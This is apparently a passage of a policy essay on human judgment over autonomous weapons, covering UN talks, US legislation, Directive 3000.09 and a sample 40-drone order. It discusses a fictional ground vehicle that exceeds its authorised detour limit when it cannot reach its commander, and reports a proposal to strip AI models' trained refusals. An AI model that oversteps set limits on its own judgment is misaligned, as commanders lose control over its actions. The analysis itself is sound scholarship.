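The states that want a treaty do not all agree, but many have accepted a text based on limits. In September 2025 Brazil told the UN talks, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft under discussion was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported working from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

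So fewer people support the strict rule than the slogans suggest. Many who want a treaty would insist on a human decision when the target is a person but accept other limits instead when it is a tank.

### From "meaningful human control" to the UN text

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when Article 36, a small British disarmament group, called for such control over individual attacks, and not only over the weapon's design or the general plan. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them. Campaigners later gave the phrase a wider meaning. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots told the UN talks that a user's working understanding of a system is a key component of meaningful human control.

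Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. A draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the draft no longer contained that prohibition. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) says only that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law, and that states "should ensure" it.

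"Context-appropriate" control can vary with the situation, so the term cannot mean that a person must approve every attack. The draft's definition leads to the same conclusion because, like the American one, it covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. A drone that must wait for approval would fall outside it. People control the weapons it does cover by limiting their targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and by having a way to switch them off.

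The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report contains a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, also found that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the experts' last day that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report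 understated the progress made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

The member states met in November but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Because decisions require consensus, their opposition blocked treaty negotiations. The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

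The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". That is a fair description of the drafting, but no state has taken on a new legal duty, let alone a duty to have a person approve each attack.

### The US Senate's provisions

Some campaigners look to national law instead. ARI, for example, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Congress should write a minimum of human involvement into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved towards this in June 2026 in its draft of the annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

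The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase already used in Pentagon policy without a clear definition. The committee tried to clarify it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to test systems against adversaries who adapt, and keep a register of failures and near misses. Nuclear weapons are the only weapons for which the draft prohibits using AI or autonomy to decide on a launch or detonation. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

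Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona sponsored an amendment that would write the existing Pentagon policy into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the decisions that lead to a strike. Days before the committee acted, President Trump had ordered a new version of the policy within 90 days and told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. The Arms Control Association found that the amendment's text mostly follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed and takes substantial portions from one by Kelly.

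The text does not require a person to approve each strike. A swarm could meet every listed requirement while attacking by default, as long as an operator watched and had a working stop button. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December 2026, and there appears to be no public report on whether these provisions will survive.

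### Eight drones and one site

A rule that a person must approve every attack depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose the battalion's operator finds a launcher beside a farmhouse, and the orchestrator sends eight drones to strike it at two-minute intervals, so the last arrives 14 minutes after the first.

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which could mean a single explosion or all eight together. Some states, including the United Kingdom, declared when they joined that they would assess military advantage over an attack as a whole rather than its separate parts. That favours treating the eight strikes as one attack. The duty to call off an attack when the facts change favours treating them as separate attacks, because someone has to keep checking whether the facts have changed.

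| What one approval covers | Approvals needed | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| One drone's strike | Eight | The site before each strike |
| One site | One | The site before the first strike, and the number of drones |
| Every launcher in the search area | None during the mission | Launchers in general, before take-off |

If the operator approves all eight strikes at once, and each drone has a 0.5 chance of destroying the launcher regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 0.996. The first drone contributes 0.5 of that and the eighth only 0.004, yet the eighth may be just as dangerous to the people in the farmhouse. If the operator instead approves the strikes one at a time and stops when a picture shows the launcher destroyed, the chance of success is the same, but the average number of strikes falls from eight to about two.

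Software could also check the damage and stop, so this saving does not by itself require a person. But a person might notice something the software was not told to look for, such as neighbours running in to help the crew. Waiting for a person's approval takes time, and the launcher may drive away between strikes. An operator studying one farmhouse is also not watching the other 32 drones.

A sensible compromise would let one approval cover several drones if it specifies the target object, the maximum number of strikes and a short time limit. The drones would need a new approval once the time ran out or someone new appeared at the site.

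### Approving a group of targets

The main objection to this view is that if one approval can cover eight drones, it is hard to see why it cannot cover eight launchers. A commander who, before take-off, authorises attacks on every launcher in the search area is also approving attacks. If that counts, the rule requires only that limits be set in advance. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, reaches the related conclusion that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and define human judgment across the whole process of an attack.

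Supporters of approval can reply with a distinction that In den Bosch, the chair, drew on the experts' last day. In a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the targets themselves. With a class of targets, the system decides which objects in the class to attack. In den Bosch was explaining which weapons count as autonomous, not when an approval is valid, but the distinction also applies to approvals. One approval could cover a specific group, such as six launchers that the operator can see parked in a field, whereas approving a class, such as "any launcher in the search area", leaves the choice of each target to software.

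The reply works as long as the group does not change. If two launchers leave the field and a fuel lorry drives in, something has to determine which vehicles the operator approved. Software can track them, but it may lose one behind a wood and follow the wrong vehicle on the other side. Approval would therefore have to lapse for any vehicle the drones lose sight of, and could never extend to one that arrives later.

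This keeps the view distinct from one based on limits alone, but it makes many attacks depend on a working link. Over four hours, many launchers are likely to appear one at a time and without warning, and each would need a new approval. When the link is down, the drones would not be allowed to attack a launcher, even one that is about to fire.

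## The view that commanders should set intent and limits and leave the rest to machines

Under the second view, the commander states a mission's purpose and limits before launch, and the machines choose how to carry it out. The mission can continue without a working link because the commander has already made the main judgments. Supporters take their model from mission command, under which human subordinates already work this way. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes the arrangement as delegating control to a machine while keeping command. Some supporters also think that approving single strikes achieves little. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that requests for approval come far too late in the process. They would rather govern a system's behaviour continuously than rely on someone to step in occasionally.

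### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, four researchers in Australia, call their version meaningful human command. They contrast it with meaningful human control, in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They argue that such control conflicts with autonomy because it makes little sense to deploy an autonomous machine and then restrict it so that someone can supervise it. They see the same conflict between people, since a superior who controls each action of a platoon leader has delegated nothing. In their view, human judgment should therefore set the purpose of the mission, the risk that the commander will accept, and the limits on what the machine may do. The machine works out the method, and it may divide its task and pass the parts to other machines.

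Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control usually share: trained and well-informed operators, a way to intervene with enough time to use it, predictable and well-tested machines, and accountability throughout a system's life. A commander who relies on limits needs the training, testing and accountability at least as much as one who controls the machines more closely. Only the ability to intervene in time conflicts with autonomy, so the disagreement is only over whether a mission may continue without it.

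In 2023, Devitt introduced a proposal for "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. The comparison suits a drone that loses contact, since its commander can no longer give it instructions. Both kinds of directive are weak in the same way because they cover only the situations someone thought of.

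### Which principles a machine can meet

In 2020 Robert Bunker, a counterterrorism specialist who taught at the US Army War College, assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He was sceptical, writing in a passage quoted by AUSA, which published the paper, that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Several of his verdicts were "yes and no", meaning that the answer depends on context. A machine might meet a principle in a simple task but fail in a complicated one. Hepworth and colleagues revised four of the verdicts.

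| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | A machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent gives the machine goals and constraints to plan with |
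| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | They state a result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | A machine can solve a local problem that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | A machine can calculate risks and compare them |

The verdicts on shared understanding and risk look too generous. Hepworth and colleagues themselves report that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, mostly with questionnaires, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". On risk, software can calculate a 10 per cent chance that a drone will hit a farmhouse, but in U.S. Army doctrine the commander accepts that risk, which includes answering for the result.

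### The casualty and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues support their verdicts with a fictional rescue. A soldier lies unconscious beside a burning armoured vehicle and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air, so the commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered track, and a well-hidden path that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the track and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle is to notify the commander and recommend what to do.

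The track turns out to be dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, which is within its authority, and it reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

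Few people would object to that detour. On a 40-minute journey, 5 per cent is two minutes and 7 per cent is less than three, while waiting at the tree could have killed the soldier. But the vehicle put the intent ahead of a limit when nobody could stop it. An attack drone designed in the same way might strike after its authorised hours because destroying another launcher would serve the mission's purpose. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, wants the opposite default for high-stakes actions, with the system pausing and then aborting if authority does not arrive in time.

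The two defaults suit different tasks. Doing nothing endangers a casualty, whereas a drone that holds back can usually attack later, unless the launcher is about to fire. The story also shows how easily an order can omit something that one more sentence would have covered, since the commander said when to ask but not what to do if no answer came.

### The Air Force's doctrine and the drone light show

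Swarms give commanders another reason to delegate. In the drone displays above big sporting events, a central system sets each drone's exact position. Enloe, writing in a personal capacity, argues that a military swarm run this way would contradict US Air Force doctrine, under which commanders centralise command, distribute control and decentralise execution. A commander could not give such a swarm a mission-type order, because the central system would have to keep sending specific instructions to every drone. Linking all the drones to one another would not solve the problem, because they would still depend on a constant flow of data.

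Enloe would instead give each drone three rules from a computer model of flocking birds: avoid collisions, regulate speed and stay near the others. The commander could then shape the whole swarm by changing its size, fuel limits or manoeuvres, or the airspace it must avoid. Scharre calls a swarm that responds to its surroundings under a commander's intent "the ultimate in decentralized execution". Such a swarm has no central controller, so an enemy cannot cripple or hijack all of it at once.

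Enloe accepts that such a swarm would be less precise and suggests it may not need precision. That is reasonable for the spacing between drones, but not for an attack near a farmhouse. The argument concerns navigation and flying in formation, so it supports decentralised flight but does not show that the choice of targets should also be decentralised.

### An order for forty drones

The commander of the battalion's 40 drones might put intent and limits into an order like this:

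- Intent: Keep rockets off the river bridge while the brigade crosses it this morning. Find launchers in the search area and destroy those that could fire on the bridge.
- Area: Search and attack only inside the 10 km by 10 km box. Attack nothing within 300 metres of a building marked on the map.
- Hours: Begin no attack before 06:00 or after 10:00.
- Targets: Attack only vehicles that carry rocket launchers. Attack no other vehicles and no people on foot.
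- Number: Attack at most 12 launchers, with at most two drones each.
- Lost link: A drone that has had no contact with the operator for one minute may not begin an attack. It searches for ten more minutes and then flies home.

Each line settles some later decisions and leaves others to the operator or the software.

| Line | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Launchers within range of the bridge matter most | Whether a launcher with no rockets left is still worth attacking |
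| Area | No drone follows a launcher out of the box or attacks one beside a marked house | Which drone searches where, and whether anyone is standing near a launcher in the open |
| Hours | Attacks stop at 10:00 | Whether a drone already diving at 10:00 carries on |
| Targets | Lorries, radars and people on foot are off limits | Whether a particular object is a launcher or a lorry loaded with pipes |
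| Number | A second drone may follow a miss but a third may not, so the swarm makes at most 24 strikes | Whether the first drone missed, and which 12 launchers to attack if there are more |
| Lost link | A drone that is cut off does not attack | How the others cover the ground it leaves |

The order settles where, when and how much force the swarm may use, but not what a particular object is or who is standing next to it, and the legal duties of distinction and proportionality depend on those last two facts. The commander could add a limit against attacking when anyone is within 100 metres, but launchers usually have crews, so the drones would almost never attack. A limit that exempted the crew would require the software to tell a soldier from a farmer. This view allows an operator to check such things and call off an attack while the link works, but the order does not depend on the operator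 doing so.

The limit on numbers works differently from the rest, because it reduces the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. If one in ten of the objects labelled as launchers is really a lorry, a swarm without a limit that attacked 60 of them would hit about six lorries, while a swarm limited to 12 would hit about one. In practice, the mistakes may cluster. All 40 drones run the same recognition software, so if one mislabels a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher, the others probably would too. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, makes this point about AI in general: every copy of a model can share the same flaw, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. If a convoy of lorries carrying pipes drove through the box, all 12 attacks could be wrong, and the limit might be the only thing preventing more.

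### Whether a machine can follow intent

The order works only if the software can use its first line. Hepworth and colleagues think it can, once someone has put the intent into a form the machine can process. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, argues instead that these systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" or judge the moral weight of the outcomes they predict. It concludes that people must keep the ability to intervene at every level.

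Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, runs dozens of AI agents at home. These are programs built on AI models that pursue a goal over many steps. His agents look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it within his intent, even when they cannot reach him. Nichols says he learned how to express intent to them only after some failures. His experience shows that agents can pursue a stated purpose without supervision, but a bad purchase costs only money. He would start military trials with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning before weapons.

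Test results do not give a general answer either. Nichols cites an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts. The same model failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who has seen a lieutenant do something hard can usually assume that the lieutenant can do easier things, but this assumption is unsafe with an AI model. Nichols therefore proposes certifying agents for particular missions.

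Much of the disagreement comes from using "follow intent" for two abilities. One is to choose, from the permitted options, the one that best serves a stated purpose. Software can do this, and the ground vehicle does it when it slows down to raise less dust. The other is to notice that the order no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the brigade finishes crossing the bridge at 08:30. A lieutenant listening to the radio would realise that further attacks protect nobody and ask whether to stop. The drones would go on attacking launchers until 10:00, unless someone had connected the brigade's position to the orchestrator and made the end of the crossing a stopping condition. An AI model that followed the radio traffic might work out that the crossing had ended and the attacks no longer served their purpose, but the commander would then depend on an inference that nobody had tested for this mission.

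Hepworth and colleagues rely mainly on communication as a substitute for noticing. The machine repeats the order back before it leaves, reports changes, and requests guidance when it reaches a limit. This works for problems that show up as a number, such as a 7 per cent delay. But if the crossing ended, no drone would be any closer to a limit, so none would request guidance.

Rehearsal could help here. *Mission Command 2.0* (King, 2018) describes how General James Mattis prepared the 1st Marine Division to invade Iraq in 2003. At the division's headquarters, marines moved more than 6,000 Lego blocks, representing every vehicle, across a model of the country. The exercise helped Mattis see that another task force would be on the same road as the division at the same time. It also let the officers agree in advance on decisions they might have to make. A battalion could rehearse the drone mission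 in simulation and ask at each stage what would make the order pointless. Someone would probably mention an early crossing, and the battalion would add a line to the order to cover it.

### Refusal and punishment

A human officer can also argue against foolish orders and must refuse clearly unlawful ones. Hepworth and colleagues give the machine no comparable power. They would have designers build in constraints and preferences that reflect the ethical, legal and doctrinal factors that shape a commander's own decisions, so that the machine avoids the actions its designers have excluded.

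Such constraints last only as long as the people who control the software want them to. Nichols thinks that military engineers could remove the refusals that companies train into AI models, because they get in the way of the mission. The engineers would train the models on the law of war instead, and officials would test the result before a unit receives it. Removing the refusals may be sensible, since many were designed for civilian users, but the proposal also shows that engineers can change what a machine refuses to do. The revision of Pentagon policy that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is meant to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command", but Nichols replies that a system must be able to break a rule before it can show respect.

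The nearest substitute is a limit that the commander cannot change. If headquarters locked the 300-metre rule around buildings, the drones would not carry out a battalion commander's order to attack a farmhouse. Oktenli would put such checks outside the AI model, so that an enemy who deceives the model cannot bypass them. A locked limit can be more reliable than a frightened lieutenant, but it blocks only what someone at headquarters foresaw. It also offers no protection if the unlawful order comes from headquarters.

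An agent cannot be punished. It has, in Nichols's words, "no career to end", and in law it has no guilty mind. The commander therefore bears all the responsibility and may have to answer for tasks that no person wrote. For this reason, Nichols would keep records of every model version, order, task and human intervention. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of people behind the use of such a system, and they would hold the whole military unit accountable. How the law divides responsibility among those people is a separate question.

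Punishment also deters, and here machines have some advantage. Engineers can correct a flaw in every copy of a program, whereas an army has to train and discipline its soldiers one by one. But they can correct the flaw only after someone has noticed it.

Calling a machine a subordinate can also lead soldiers to expect too much of it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. The soldiers might take this for affection and start to treat the vehicle like a military dog. Soldiers who expect loyalty from a machine may also expect it to use common sense on their behalf. The sociologist Anthony King, who wrote about Mattis's rehearsals, rejects the idea of machines as equal partners. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), King interviewed 123 insiders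 in the United States, Britain and Israel for the book *AI, Automation, and War* and concluded that AI is not replacing people in war.

### Software that lets generals command squads

Some officers fear the opposite, that software will let senior officers decide everything and so end mission command among people. Bolton (2017) already complained in *Overkill* that the U.S. Army's command software inhibited mission command, and an Australian Army article on The Cove asks whether digital systems will help units decide or "quietly centralise" their decisions.

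In the Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, Major Wayne Culbreth describes how this could happen. The U.S. Army is testing a command system that shows a brigade headquarters and a company commander much the same map and video. The brigade has a staff of 150 to interpret them, but the company commander may be in a cellar under artillery fire with one tablet, while the second-in-command organises supplies and the first sergeant moves the wounded. Senior officers who can watch a squad live may feel as if they were there and start giving it instructions from seven kilometres away. Culbreth compares this with the French army of 1940, which was too slow because it insisted on central control. The remedy would be software permissions that match the level of control the army wants, so that a brigade could watch a company's drones but not direct them.

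King's research suggests that officers can choose to delegate even when technology would let them control operations centrally. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American special operations forces in Iraq, had live video that would have let him run raids himself. Subordinates used to wake him to approve strikes, but he usually knew only what they had just told him, and he came to see his approval as "a rubber stamp that slowed the process". He delegated those decisions, under a policy he called "Eyes On, Hands Off". To keep his subordinates working towards the same goals, he held a two-hour briefing almost every day, which grew to 7,000 participants. Mattis's division, which had much poorer technology, also delegated. King concludes that mission command today depends much less on individual officers improvising than on commanders sharing an understanding and agreeing on many decisions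 in advance.

This is good evidence that live video need not lead to micromanagement, though King acknowledges that two generals are too few to prove a trend. But drones remove an obstacle that protected human subordinates from micromanagement. A general who wanted to move a squad had to go through officers who could object or point out that the road was mined. The same general can move 40 drones by changing a setting. Culbreth's permissions therefore matter more for drones than for infantry.

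A subtler kind of centralisation can occur even if every general shows restraint. Captain Theo Lipsky, who teaches at West Point, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* that an army whose commanders all consult the same AI model has centralised its thinking in that model. U.S. Army doctrine values mission command partly for the ingenuity of subordinates, and commanders who consult the same model may all come up with the same idea. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article in the U.S. Army War College's journal, argues instead that software can strengthen mission command by giving each unit only the information relevant to it. That would help Culbreth's company commander, but whoever sets the filter would then decide what information the commander receives.

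Lipsky's argument applies even more strongly to the sample order. When Moltke left decisions to his officers, many different people made them. If ten battalions give ten different orders to ten swarms, each order leaves the same questions open, such as what counts as a launcher and whether the first strike missed, and the same software settles them every time. Although execution is decentralised, with each drone acting without waiting for approval, the judgment behind it is more centralised than in any human army because it comes from the few people who trained and configured the software.

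The analogy with mission command therefore holds for the form of the order. A commander can tell a swarm its purpose, its limits and when to ask for guidance, and leave routes, spacing and the assignment of tasks to the software. The analogy fails where mission command depends on the subordinate being a person who can be trusted, refuse an order and be punished. Intent carries over only in part, because a good officer may break the letter of an order to serve its purpose, but an attack drone should use the purpose only to choose between actions that the limits already allow. Such a drone is closer to Mattis's marines, who had rehearsed many of their decisions in advance, than to Moltke's generals. A limit on target types also works only as well as the software can recognise those targets, and the commander who signs the order usually cannot check this alone.

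## The view that human judgment is spread over design, authorisation and use

A commander who sends out 40 drones relies on the judgment of people far from the battlefield. Engineers chose the pictures that taught the software to recognise a launcher, testers decided that its error rate was acceptable, and officials allowed the army to use it. Supporters of the third view count all these decisions as human judgment over the use of force, along with the limits the commander sets and the operator's actions during the mission. They do not insist that a person approve each strike. The United States has made this view official policy, and Britain and NATO have adopted similar positions.

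### Targeting as a chain of decisions

Ekelhof (2018), a Dutch legal scholar, gave the view much of its theory in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. Ekelhof objected that the debate about autonomous weapons concentrated on the moment of attack and overlooked how armed forces choose targets. NATO describes that work as a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff find possible targets, check them against the law and the rules of engagement, and rank them.
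3. Specialists work out which weapons would have the desired effect and what harm they might do to civilians.
4. The commander decides, and the headquarters assigns forces.
5. The unit plans the mission and carries it out.
6. Analysts assess the result and pass it to the people planning the next attacks.

A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target. By the time the pilot releases the bomb, analysts have identified the building, specialists have estimated the harm to civilians, and a commander has approved the strike. Many ordinary air strikes would show little human control if it were measured only by what the pilot sees.

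This account best fits planned attacks on known targets, but the battalion's drones are looking for launchers that nobody has found yet. Before take-off, the staff can decide that launchers are lawful targets and choose a suitable warhead, but they cannot estimate the harm to civilians around a launcher whose position they do not know. Someone has to make that judgment during the mission, or the commander has to rely on limits set in advance.

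A chain of people can also pass an error along. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A person who checked only the coordinates at the last step would not have caught the mistake, which supports Ekelhof's emphasis on the earlier phases. But adding people to the chain does not guarantee that someone will catch an error. Suppose three people check a target and each would catch half of all errors. If they check independently, one error in eight gets through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the second and third simply trust the first, half of the errors get through.

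Britain took a similar view in *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a paper for the UN talks in 2018, which described points of human control throughout a weapon's development and use. The Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand. NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 that call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility, but it leaves members to decide who must do what.

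### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are more detailed. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

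A standard this flexible would be hard to enforce on its own, but the directive adds specific duties. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for input. Under that rule, an attack drone could not exceed its limit without an answer, as the supply vehicle did in Hepworth and colleagues' story. Operators must also have training, a display they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

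The directive distinguishes three classes of weapon by who selects the target. The middle class is a subset of autonomous weapons.

| Class | What defines it | Example from the 40-drone mission |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | The operator marks six launchers parked in a field, and the drones attack those six |
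| Operator-supervised autonomous | It can select and attack targets itself, but an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | The drones attack any launcher in the search area unless the operator stops them |
| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator | The drones keep attacking launchers after losing contact with the operator |

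Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones that the operator has selected, and decide when to fire. But the directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a class of targets, as the chair of the UN talks did, so "any launcher in the search area" is too broad a selection for a semi-autonomous weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval by senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before a unit receives it for operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks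 to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a legal review. They must review the weapon again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks. They may select only objects as targets, and not people.
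- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robot vehicles, again by attacking only objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

If the battalion's swarm attacked launchers by default, it would need the review even with an operator ready to stop it, because the swarm searches for targets instead of defending something. But the exemption for the defence of drones could be read broadly. Unlike the exemption for bases, it does not mention sudden or massed attacks, so a battalion might argue that a drone is defending the swarm when it destroys an anti-aircraft gun that has not yet fired.

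The armed service that wants a weapon usually decides first whether an exemption applies. It must document that decision, but the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons advises only when a service or agency asks. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing rules or the basic requirement for human judgment. Congress now requires notice within 30 days of any waiver, including the reasons for it, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project. Until 2029, Congress also requires yearly reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

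Outsiders have little evidence of how strict the review is in practice. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The most demanding part of the policy had therefore gone unused for about ten years. After the revision, a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

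The directive does not require a person in the loop. It provides a way to approve weapons that select and attack targets without an operator, and the Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have been describing what the Pentagon prefers to do.

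The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, cyber capabilities or mines. An unarmed scout drone is therefore exempt on its own, even if its pictures guide an attack, and so is supply software. Tests, exercises and experiments do not need the approval required before fielding. Companies in the Orchestrator challenge could therefore demonstrate, without that approval, a swarm that selects its own targets. Approval would become necessary only when a unit wanted to use the swarm in operations.

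### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and also requires a review every year. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the revision. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The latest public version of the directive is from 2023.

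The short deadline worried some senators. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

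Commentators have read more into the memorandum's passage on accountability than it contains. At CSIS, Bondar and Mande write that it places accountability at every level of command, and they use this to argue for wider coverage of software. The memorandum does use that phrase, but it makes commanders accountable for meeting "these obligations", which concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and the privacy and civil liberties of Americans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) encourages the broader reading by promising "clear lines of accountability" without mentioning those subjects. Officers remain accountable for attacks under the law of war and military law, but the memorandum adds no duty on the use of force.

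The memorandum's rules on reliability are more relevant to drones. AI systems must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action. The government must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Arms Control Association reported that Anthropic had refused contract changes earlier in 2026 that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum moves some of the judgment from the companies that design AI models to officials.

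Officials who carry more of the judgment need the time and staff to exercise it. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the proposed funding of its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Pressure to approve weapons quickly is also growing, at least for defences against drones. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such defences as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Officials would have to do this even when they had good reasons to refuse. Bases need protection from drones, but applying the same incentive to swarms would weaken the authorisation stage on which this view depends.

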